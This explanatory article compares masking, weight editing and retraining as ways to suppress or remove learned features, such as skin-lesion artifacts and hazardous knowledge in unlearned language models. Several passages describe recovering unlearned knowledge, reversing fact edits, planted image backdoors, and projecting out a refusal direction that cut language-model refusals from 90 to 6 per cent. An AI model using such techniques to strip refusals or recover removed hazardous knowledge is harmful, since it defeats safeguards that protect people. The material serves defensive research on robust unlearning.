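# Suppressing versus removing a learned feature in neural networks

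## Learned features, and three ways to act on an unwanted one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Training sometimes leaves a network with something its developers never wanted, such as a misleading shortcut or dangerous knowledge, and they can try to get rid of it afterwards. If the attempt works, the unwanted thing stops showing in the outputs, either because the network no longer contains it (removal) or because the network still contains it but something keeps it from having an effect (suppression).

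Skin cancer classification is a well-studied example. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a large archive of skin photographs, which researchers use to train classifiers, networks that sort images into categories, here "benign" and "malignant". Many of the photographs show a coloured patch, a kind of sticking plaster, beside the lesion. In the copy of the data used in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images have such patches and none of the 2,513 malignant ones do. Patches are irrelevant to whether a lesion is cancerous, but Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found that a network trained on ISIC images in the ordinary way learns to use them as evidence that it is benign. The patch is an artifact, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training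 data for reasons irrelevant to the task. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that such a network could miss a cancer in a patient wearing a plaster. Suppose the developers correct the classifier, and a patch no longer changes the diagnosis.

The second case is a language model that learned hazardous facts from its training text. Unlearning methods aim to make a trained model forget chosen data or knowledge. A standard test of unlearning is WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark. *ICCU* (2026) reports that it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Developers usually also run a general-knowledge test, often MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, to see whether the model has lost anything else. Suppose that after unlearning, the WMDP score drops to the level of random guessing and the MMLU score hardly changes.

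Both models now pass their tests, but we still need to know what has changed inside them. The language model may still have the biology knowledge it was meant to lose. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail once someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. This compression rounds the weights, which can't teach the model biology, so if the answers come back, the knowledge was still in the model.

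### Weights, activations and directions

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every input. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input, such as a photograph or sentence, so they differ from input to input. The readout is the later part of the network, which turns activations into an answer.

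If a layer outputs *d* numbers, each input becomes a point in *d*-dimensional space. Much research on how networks work internally assumes that a feature, meaning a property of the input or a piece of knowledge that the network can represent and use, corresponds to a direction in this space. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state this "linear representation hypothesis" in terms of h(x), the activations for input x, and φ, the direction of the feature. The projection φ · h(x), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, approximately measures how strongly the feature is present. Adding a multiple of φ to the activations should shift the output as if the feature had grown stronger.

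The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and it lists counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. It also cautions that although researchers have found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may represent refusal elsewhere too. Erasing one direction may therefore leave other copies of a feature in place.

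Directions can also overlap, because networks seem to hold more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a small network that squeezes 16 features into 4 numbers and reconstructs them. In some training runs, two chosen features ended up on one axis, pointing in nearly opposite directions. This happened in 13 of 240 runs when the two features occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 under the setting that most strongly kept them from occurring together in the data. Deleting a shared axis deletes the wanted feature along with the unwanted one, which is one reason a developer might settle for silencing the unwanted feature.

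### Encoded is not the same as used

A network encodes a feature when its activations contain information about that feature. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a separate model trained to predict the feature from the activations. A network uses a feature when the feature affects its output. Networks encode features without using them more often than one might expect.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a very simple example of a network that computes a value without using it. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are (0, 1, 0). A probe would read i + j perfectly from the first intermediate value, but changing that value would not affect the output because its weight is zero.

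Testing whether a network uses what it encodes requires intervening on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from the activations and measured the effect on the network's main task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applied the same idea to small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, trained to complete strings of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the depth direction on those versions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link between a closing bracket and its opening partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by just over one. The deletion showed that the network can do without the depth direction,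 although further interventions suggested that the direction helps to compute where the attention goes.

Large models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been told to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the activations into about 16,000 component features and ranked the features first by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how much they affected the model's True/False answer. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from this shared set flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped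 1 per cent.

A model can also use information that a probe mostly misses. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that influenced the count although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the activations at the same objects, but those activations no longer affected the output. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent, nor does its success prove that the model uses it.

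### A network with two numbers

A toy example makes it possible to follow every step. The input consists of two numbers, the first measuring evidence from the lesion and the second the strength of an artifact. The first layer merely copies them. For one patient the activation is a = (2, 3). The readout has weights w = (1, 1) and bias −3, and it computes

score = (1 × 2) + (1 × 3) − 3 = 2.

A score above zero means "malignant", so the network gives that answer. Without the artifact, the activation would have been (2, 0), the score −1 and the answer "benign", so the artifact alone decides the diagnosis. It pushes the score towards "malignant", unlike the ISIC patches, which push it towards "benign". The artifact could be, for example, a ruler that doctors mostly placed beside lesions that worried them. The network encodes the artifact in the second activation and uses it through the second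 readout weight.

There are three ways to act on the artifact. A mask at inference sets the second activation to zero every time the network runs, without changing any weights. In real networks, no single number holds the artifact, so the mask needs a computed direction. An edit changes chosen weights directly, here the second readout weight from 1 to 0. Training again finds new weights using data in which the artifact no longer predicts the label, starting either from the existing weights (fine-tuning) or from scratch (retraining).

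| Network | First layer puts out | Readout receives | Readout weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | 2, malignant |
| Masked | (2, 3) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | −1, benign |
| Edited | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | −1, benign |
| Trained again (one possible result) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | −1, benign |

The last three rows would agree for any patient, because all three altered networks compute the first input minus 3. They are the same function, so no test that looks only at inputs and outputs can tell them apart. They differ in what it would take to restore the artifact's effect. Switching off the mask brings back this patient's original score of 2, as does resetting one weight in the edited network. Resetting that weight in the last network has no effect, because the first layer no longer passes the artifact on.

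### Why the scores agree in practice

Real networks altered in different ways rarely compute the same function, but their scores can be very close. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, tried all three kinds of intervention on an image classifier with a planted backdoor, a small trigger pattern that made it assign 99.94 per cent of the images carrying the pattern to a wrong class. With 20 cleaned images, a mask reduced that rate to 6.21 per cent and a form of fine-tuning reduced it to 6.32 per cent. An edit to the weights reduced it to 0.26 per cent. The mask and the fine-tuning method both come from Anders and colleagues, who say that the mask only "suppresses" an artifact because the weights cannot adapt, yet the two methods scored almost the same on the backdoor test.

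Overall accuracy is even less informative. In Yang and colleagues' work on the ISIC patches, it stayed between 79 and 80.5 per cent for every version of the classifier, corrected or not, while the difference between images with and without patches changed.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy (%) | Without patches (%) | With patches (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
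| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned images | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| Fine-tuned with the artifact added across classes | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Weights edited | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

A developer who looked only at the first column of figures would not know that anything had changed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that test data often contain the same misleading correlation as the training data, so a network that exploits it keeps scoring well. A good correction should lower accuracy on images with the artifact, as it does here by 25 points for the edited network, because some of the earlier correct answers depended on the artifact. Damage to the network also lowers accuracy, but the column without patches helps to distinguish the two. By that measure, both fine-tuned versions lost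 some real ability to classify images.

Splitting the test set this way shows whether the classifier still uses the patch, but not what happened to the patch feature inside the network. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that networks with the same accuracy on a forgotten class can differ internally. They applied different unlearning methods to an image classifier to make it forget the class "bird". One method trained the network on random labels and another reset some of its layers, and both resulted in an accuracy of exactly 0 per cent on birds. The researchers then inserted bird features from the original network into an intermediate layer. The network trained on random labels recognised every bird again, while the one with reset layers recognised none. Because the inserted features came from outside, the recovery shows that the later layers of the network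 trained on random labels could still use them, but not whether its earlier layers still produced them.

### Capabilities and dispositions

A developer may want to get rid of a capability, which is what a model can do when someone makes it try, or a disposition, which is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Researchers often call a disposition a propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction. For example, being able to pick the right answer to a question about dangerous pathogens is a capability, while a tendency to hold forth on subjects one knows nothing about is a disposition. AI researchers have begun to measure this tendency, which is called ultracrepidarianism.

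Capabilities and dispositions require different evidence. One clear success proves that a model has a capability, but no number of failures proves that it lacks one, because the model may have what *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls competence without showing it in performance. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can therefore confirm only that a capability is present. A disposition concerns how often a model behaves in a certain way and under what conditions, so a single instance is little evidence for or against one. Methods for measuring dispositions are also less mature. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes most existing indicators for only adding up instances of a bias, without anything like the models that relate a system's ability to the difficulty of a task.

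A reliable mask could be enough for the skin classifier, since a hospital may not mind if the classifier can still detect a plaster, as long as plasters never affect a diagnosis. Hazardous knowledge in the language model is a problem even when masked, because somebody may try to recover it.

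## Masking a feature while the network runs

An inference-time mask is an operation that a developer adds to a network's inputs, activations or outputs to stop a feature from affecting the answer without changing the weights. The mask in the two-number network set the artifact's activation to zero, changing (2, 3) to (2, 0). Other masks act at a different point or replace the feature with something other than zero.

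### Forms of mask

Most masks act on activations. The simplest mask sets chosen units (single entries in a layer's list of activations) to zero, which works if those units encode only the artifact. Otherwise, a developer can project out the artifact's direction by subtracting the activation's component along it. A variant sets that component to its average on clean inputs, because later layers learned to work with typical values and zero may be far from typical.

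Steering usually adds the same vector to the activation for every input. In the two-number network, adding (0, −3) gives our patient the desired activation, (2, 0). But suppose another patient has strong evidence of cancer and no ruler in the picture, with an activation of (5, 0) and a score of 2. Steering changes the activation to (5, −3) and the score to −1, so the network misses the cancer. Projecting out the artifact direction would have left this patient's activation unchanged.

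A mask can also act on the network's input or output. Software could paint over the ruler before the photograph reaches the classifier, so the network never computes the ruler feature for that image. An output filter lets the network produce the unwanted answer, then blocks or replaces it, as when a chat service replaces a language model's answer about pathogens with a refusal.

### How P-ClArC builds a mask

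The mask in the backdoor comparison was projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues designed for image classifiers. It starts from two sets of images, with and without the artifact. Both sets come from the same class, so that the difference between them doesn't include the difference between, say, benign and malignant lesions. The developer runs the images through the network up to a chosen layer and uses the activations there to estimate the artifact's direction, h. Anders and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to tell the two sets apart and used its weights as h.

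The direction that best separates two groups doesn't always point from one to the other. Suppose a plaster raises two activations equally, but the second also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. The classifier will rely mostly on the first, and a mask along its direction will leave much of the plaster's effect on the second in place. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore recommend a direction based on covariance:

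h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

Here t is 1 for images with the artifact and 0 for images without it, and the bars mark averages. The resulting covariance direction is a multiple of the difference between the two groups' average activations. To test this direction, the researchers inserted artifacts into images and recorded how the activations changed. In the image classifier VGG-16, the covariance direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change (1 would mean the same direction). The directions found by SVMs and similar methods had similarities below 0.6.

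The mask then corrects each activation:

a′ = a + γ(x)h

It chooses γ(x) so that the component of a′ along h equals the average on clean images. If z is the average clean activation, this requires h · a + γ(x)(h · h) = h · z, and therefore

γ(x) = (h · z − h · a) / (h · h).

In the two-number network, h is (0, 1). Suppose that hairs and skin creases sometimes look slightly like a ruler, so the second activation averages 0.5 on clean images. For our patient, γ is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, which gives

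a′ = (2, 3) − 2.5 × (0, 1) = (2, 0.5).

The score falls from 2 to 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the diagnosis changes to "benign". A network with readout weights (1, 0) and a bias of −2.5 would give every patient the same score as the masked network does. Anders and colleagues show that a linear readout can always absorb the mask this way, turning it into a stored mask.

P-ClArC assumes that clean images hardly vary along h. If they do vary, the mask changes them too. A clean image with activation (2.7, 0) scores −0.3 ("benign"), but the mask changes the activation to (2.7, 0.5) and the score to 0.2 ("malignant").

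### What the mask achieves and what it damages

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on a VGG-16 classifier for the ISIC 2019 skin images. When they added the plaster direction to the activations of a middle layer, to simulate a plaster in every photograph, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.30. The mask restored it to 0.96. This recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mask subtracts the same direction that the test added. At the input layer, the mask raised the probability from 0.38 to 0.83 even though the estimated direction didn't represent plasters.

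Their tests with artifacts in the images themselves are more convincing. On handwritten digits they had coloured, the masked network was more accurate than the original, whereas masking a random direction greatly reduced accuracy. They also made heatmaps of how much each part of an image contributes to the answer. On the example photographs of moles with plasters, the mask in a deep layer reduced the plaster's contribution and increased the mole's.

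The direction can also capture features that merely occur alongside the artifact. In the ImageNet photo collection, the stole pictures with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole. In a deep layer, the mask intended for the corners mainly reduced the influence of the stole. Another network, which classified faces by gender, treated shirt collars as a sign of a man. Few women in the data wore collars, so Anders and colleagues estimated the direction from pictures of men. In the deepest layer they tried, the mask fixed 3.1 per cent of the network's errors on women but introduced errors for 0.9 per cent of the women previously classified correctly. Because the network was already about 94 per cent accurate, the mask caused more errors among women than it fixed.

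In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found much greater damage when they masked several artifacts at once. On ISIC 2019 they targeted plasters, pen marks and reflections. They also tested a conditional version, reactive correction (R-ClArC), which first runs the network normally. If the network predicts a class associated with an artifact, and a detector finds that artifact in the image, the later layers run again with the mask on. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and on images to which the researchers added a reflection.

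| Network | Clean: no mask | Clean: always masked | Clean: conditional mask | Reflection: no mask | Reflection: always masked | Reflection: conditional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

The permanent mask harmed EfficientNet-B0 most. Its F1 score on clean images, a measure that drops when a network performs poorly on rarer classes, fell from 82.0 to 8.5 per cent. This suggests that the network assigned nearly every lesion to the largest class, common moles, which are benign. If so, the mask led it to classify malignant lesions as benign, the kind of error that correcting for plasters is supposed to prevent.

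Bareeva and colleagues attribute the damage to overlapping directions. Clean photographs of pale skin or white patches, both of which may matter for the diagnosis, strongly activated the reflection direction. A feature can also be an artifact for one class and useful for another. For example, a network that learned to recognise horses by the hurdles they jump may represent hurdles much like stripes, which it needs to recognise zebras. Anders and colleagues had seen hardly any change on clean ImageNet pictures, but they masked one artifact at a time. In a synthetic set of bird images with ten artifacts, masking all ten reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3 to 3.6 per cent, while the conditional mask kept it at 93.3 per cent.

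The conditional mask avoids most of this damage, but it sometimes fails to switch on. Bareeva and colleagues give this as the reason for VGG-16's poor result on reflections. When the mask switches on, it can still distort useful features in that image. It also needs a way to detect the artifact. The simplest detector uses the network's own activations, so a mask that relies on it works only while the network continues to encode the artifact.

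Neither version reliably ends a network's dependence on an artifact. In one test, a green box in the picture acted as a backdoor. The permanent mask raised ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1 to 100 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 98.8 to 40.1 per cent. With VGG-16, the mask lowered accuracy on pictures with the box from 27.3 per cent to zero. Bareeva and colleagues conclude that suppressing a single direction may not be enough.

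Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study was more favourable to P-ClArC. They usually trained on 800 images, with only eight from each underrepresented combination of class and artifact. With correct artifact labels, P-ClArC improved the average accuracy across these combinations in all nine of their tests. The gains ranged from 0.9 points, for recognising blond hair in a data set where hair colour was correlated with gender, to 27.5 points for simple synthetic squares. However, they also fine-tuned the layers after the mask, so their scores don't isolate the mask's effect. They found no reliable rule for where to put the mask. The best position was after layer 4 in one version of the hair-colour task and after layer 6 in another version with the same artifact.

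### What linear erasure guarantees

Even if a mask works on the tested images, some trace of the artifact may remain in the activations. Linear concept erasure aims to remove all information about a concept that a linear predictor (a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant) could use. In one method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a developer trains a linear predictor of the concept, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats this on the result until new predictors do no better than guessing. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classes INLP as "predictive erasure", in contrast to methods that work directly on the covariance between activations and concept. Each round can also remove useful information, and Bareeva and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which INLP eliminated features that the task needed.

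LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a covariance method that needs no trial and error. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of a concept can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. The "if" part follows from convexity, because a linear predictor's average loss on the examples with a given concept value is at least its loss at their average activation. If that average is the same for every value, the predictor gives the same answer there each time, so it can't beat a constant guess.

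Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared change:

r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − ā)

W rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction.

The covariance direction is parallel to the difference between the two groups' averages, so P-ClArC makes the averages equal when it fixes the component along that direction. By the theorem, a linear predictor then can't detect whether the artifact is present in the images used to estimate the direction. With an SVM direction, the averages may still differ, and this guarantee doesn't hold.

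Equal averages can hide a great deal, as a case from medicine shows. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so in X-rays the tube and the diagnosis tend to occur together. Suppose that, after erasure, one activation has these values:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 10 | 4 |
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −6 |

If 80 per cent of patients with a tube and 20 per cent of those without a tube have a collapsed lung, the average value is 2 in both groups, so a linear predictor of the tube can't beat a constant guess. But if the diagnosis is known, a simple threshold shows whether a patient has a tube. A nonlinear predictor can tell without the diagnosis, because each of the four combinations of tube and diagnosis has a different value.

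He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same pattern in real X-rays. After LEACE, they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Similar leaks persisted in all four image models they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes. They prove that when concept and task are correlated, no method can block linear prediction both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis without also destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis. They also warn against the common check of training a linear probe after erasure and seeing whether it performs at chance. LEACE guarantees chance performance on the data used to fit it, so the result is not evidence about new data.

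These gaps affect the network itself, because the layers after the mask are usually nonlinear and might use information that a linear predictor can't. Belrose and colleagues say that erasure stops a network from using a concept only if the predictors it blocks are expressive enough compared with the network. The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time, so for deep networks they propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to each layer in turn but doesn't change the weights that compute the concept.

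### When a mask is enough

A mask may be enough for a hospital that runs the skin classifier on its own computers and always applies the mask. The mask is also quick to prepare, since Delzer and Bender usually needed only seconds to compute a direction. Because the original weights are intact, the hospital can switch the mask off if it harms diagnoses, which is an advantage given the damage that Bareeva and colleagues measured.

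The mask works only as long as the operator keeps the pipeline as it is. Anyone who copies the weights without the mask has the original classifier, which responds to plasters as before, and doesn't need to search for a hidden feature or train anything. Developers can package the mask with the model as an extra layer, but whoever receives the file can delete that layer. For a language model with hazardous knowledge, a mask offers some protection while the company runs the model on its own servers, but none against a person who has the weights.

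Further training can also make a mask ineffective while it is still in place. Delzer and Bender froze the layers before the mask during fine-tuning because those layers could otherwise learn to represent the artifact along a new direction. The mask would then correct only the old direction, and the artifact would reach the readout along the new one. A routine update of the classifier could cause this by accident.

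Whether recipients can switch off a mask depends on which part of the system they receive. He and colleagues consider hospitals that share activations instead of X-rays, so that others can train diagnostic tools on them. If a hospital applies LEACE before sharing, the recipients can't switch it off, because they never receive the original activations. Their copy lacks the information that the projection removed, though they may still find the tube through the leaks described above.

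Researchers don't agree on what to call the effect of a mask. Anders and colleagues call it suppression, while Chakrabarti and Baranwal, in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, use "forgetting without unlearning" for a method that also leaves the weights unchanged. ERASE alters the input while the network runs, so that the network stops recognising a chosen subclass, such as one breed of dog, but still recognises others in the same broader class. Chakrabarti and Baranwal prove that this works under certain conditions.

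"Forgetting" reasonably describes the outputs, since a user of the whole system could find that it no longer recognises the breed. But the model would recognise the breed again, with no further training, as soon as someone ran it without ERASE. Chakrabarti and Baranwal describe the method more accurately when they also write that ERASE "suppresses the observable influence of private data". If a company used ERASE to meet a person's request to delete their data from a model, the data's influence on the weights would remain.

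## Editing the weights: deletions and stored masks

Editing the weights may only store a mask's arithmetic in them, leaving most of what computed or used the feature in the file. Papers on weight edits often describe them as removing or erasing a feature, and such an edit looks like a remedy because anyone with the file can delete a separate mask.

### Folding a mask into the weights

Take a mask that projects out a direction h, scaled to length 1. It changes an activation a to

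a′ = a − h(h · a) = (I − hhᵀ)a.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and hhᵀ is the matrix that picks out the component along h. Suppose the layer that writes the activation computes a = Wx + b from its own input x. Then

a′ = (I − hhᵀ)Wx + (I − hhᵀ)b.

A layer with weights (I − hhᵀ)W and bias (I − hhᵀ)b therefore puts out the masked activation by itself, and the developer can discard the mask. The developer could instead edit the layer that reads the activation. If that layer computes wa + c, it would turn the masked activation into

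wa′ + c = w(I − hhᵀ)a + c.

New readout weights w(I − hhᵀ) give the same result, although the activation keeps its component along h.

P-ClArC also adds a constant vector, hhᵀz, where z is the average clean activation. This constant goes into a bias. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) derives the folded weights and biases for both layers.

In the two-number network, with its clean average of 0.5, folding the mask into the readout gives weights of (1, 0) and a bias of −2.5. Folding it into the first layer sets the weight that copies the ruler to zero and adds a bias of 0.5. For the patient with activation (2, 3), the results are:

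| Network | First layer puts out | Readout weights | Readout bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask applied at inference | (2, 3), masked to (2, 0.5) | (1, 1) | −3 | −0.5 |
| Mask folded into the readout | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Mask folded into the first layer | (2, 0.5) | (1, 1) | −3 | −0.5 |

All three networks give every patient the same score. When the mask is in the readout, the activation still includes the full 3, so a probe could measure the ruler and a new readout could use it. If the mask is in the first layer instead, the second activation is 0.5 for every patient, and no readout can recover the ruler from it.

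This difference is less sharp in a deep network, where the layer that writes one activation reads another. Editing that layer blocks the feature one step earlier but doesn't change the layers before it. If those layers already detect the ruler from the pixels, they still will. The edit also leaves the readout's weight of 1 in place, so the ruler would affect the diagnosis again if information about it reached the second activation by another path.

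Not every mask can be folded into a linear layer. Zhu and Khalili point out that this works precisely when the operation is affine, meaning it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. P-ClArC is affine, but its conditional version, R-ClArC, is not, because it corrects only some images. If a nonlinear function stands between a layer and the point where the mask acts, the mask can only be folded into the next layer.

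Sources disagree about whether steering can be folded into a model's parameters. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that weights can't absorb a constant vector. That is true of the weight matrix, but Zhu and Khalili put the constant in the bias, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) also treats steering as a change to the bias alone.

### Folded projections in language models

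Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. A developer can keep a direction out of the stream by editing the matrices that write to it.

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) presents ProFS, a method that edits a language model's weights to make it less toxic. ProFS takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and computes the differences between their activations. It first removes the direction of the average non-toxic activation, which mostly reflects common words, and then finds the directions in which the remaining differences are largest. In GPT-2, the top two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, and the next two to general topics such as politics. ProFS projects the toxic directions out of the chosen weight matrices once, and the model then runs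 without further intervention.

Uppaal and colleagues say both that their edit, ProFS, removes toxic directions from the model and that it suppresses toxic outputs. "Suppresses" is more accurate, because ProFS edits only the second layers of the model's MLPs, the small two-layer networks inside each transformer layer. The first layers, which detect patterns in the text, keep their weights. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes ProFS as filtering out toxic directions before they enter the residual stream.

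*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) edits six matrices and acknowledges that the model's other layers can still write the same direction into the stream. The folding identity is exact only for what the six edited matrices add.

A behaviour may return even after an edit that covers all the writing matrices. Glass and colleagues tested this on five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They projected out or weakened a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and the average refusal rate fell from 90 to 6 per cent. Developers normally want refusals, but the arithmetic would be the same for an unwanted behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data, about 0.1 per cent of which was refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61 per cent, although fine-tuning had reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit in any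 model.

The models had evidently learned another way to refuse, though Glass and colleagues didn't trace it. The same fine-tuning hardly changed the refusal rate of unedited models, so the data alone don't explain the rise. Reinforcement learning with different data left the rate at 7 per cent, which suggests that the outcome depends on how strongly training rewards the lost behaviour. A developer who inspected only the weights would have found the edit almost intact in every case.

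### What different edits leave in place

Projections are one of several ways to edit weights. The table compares common edits by what they change and what they can leave behind.

| Edit | What it changes | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Readout change | How later layers use the feature | The layers that compute the feature |
| Unit pruning | Sets the weights of chosen units to zero | Copies of the feature in other units |
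| Weight dampening | Shrinks chosen weights | The same connections, but weaker |
| Closed-form fact edit | Adds a calculated matrix to existing weights | The old weights, as part of the sum |
| Layer reset | Replaces all the weights in chosen layers | Anything in the other layers |

Fine-tuning can change how a model reads out its knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, even when it is free to alter every weight. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined language models that had been fine-tuned to unlearn facts. In an MLP, the first layer computes coefficients that set how much each "value vector", a column of weights in the second layer, contributes to the output. Value vectors are thought to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Restoring the original value vectors in the unlearned models recovered almost none of the lost knowledge, so changes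 to those vectors can't have caused the forgetting. The study traced it mainly to changes in the deep layers' coefficients, which kept the models from using knowledge they still stored.

*Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) defines pruning a unit as setting all its incoming connections to zero. In the two-number network, this would remove the ruler from the activation completely, because only one unit carries it. But larger networks often spread a feature over many units. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise names in text, then pruned the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. Its F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, the score was back at 0.915, and neurons in earlier layers had come to encode the concept. Many of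 these neurons had encoded something similar before.

This experiment is weaker evidence about place names than it first appears. Pruning half a network damages much more than one concept. In another model, DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons lowered the score more than pruning the concept neurons did. The training data also included labels for place names, so the model could have used them to relearn some of what it had lost.

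Recovery doesn't always need training data. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that had unlearned concepts through pruning. They raised average accuracy on those concepts from 8 to 54 per cent with no data or retraining.

Pruning can still help against artifacts that nobody has noticed. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proposes having users approve explanations of a classifier's decisions, then pruning whatever those explanations don't cover. The resulting classifiers relied much less on hidden artifacts and were more accurate on new data.

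Weight dampening is a milder form of pruning. If a developer multiplies the ruler's readout weight by 0.1, the patient's score falls from 2 to −0.7, but a stronger ruler signal still raises the score. When Jang and colleagues inserted the original bird features into a model edited by a dampening method, its accuracy on birds rose from 1.3 per cent to as much as 48.3 per cent, which placed the method between random labels and a layer reset.

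Closed-form fact edits change what a language model says about one subject, using a formula instead of training. For example, an editor might update the answer to "The chancellor of Germany is" from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. Methods such as ROME add a simple matrix to one weight matrix W:

W′ = W + pqᵀ.

If k is the input that represents the subject, the edited layer outputs W′k = Wk + p(q · k). The second term shifts the answer to the new name. For inputs unrelated to q, that term is close to zero, so the output stays nearly the same. The old weights are still part of the sum, so subtracting pqᵀ would restore them exactly.

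Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found that the old answer can often be recovered without knowing what the editor added. They split the edited matrix into components and left out the largest, where the edit tends to be concentrated. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original next word for 94 per cent of edits in GPT2-XL, 80 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 63 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, reversed selected edits while trying to preserve others, again without the original model. In one test on GPT2-XL, 74 per cent of the answers they wanted to preserve stayed as edited, compared with 21 per cent when they only left out the largest components. Both papers present reversal as a defence against malicious edits, but their results also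 mean that overwriting a dangerous fact may not delete it.

Similar formulas can redirect a whole concept. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) edits the matrices through which a text prompt influences an image generator. After the edit, an artist's name leads to a different concept, and the generator stops imitating that artist's style. The edit changes only the connection from the prompt, so the rest of the network may still be able to produce that style.

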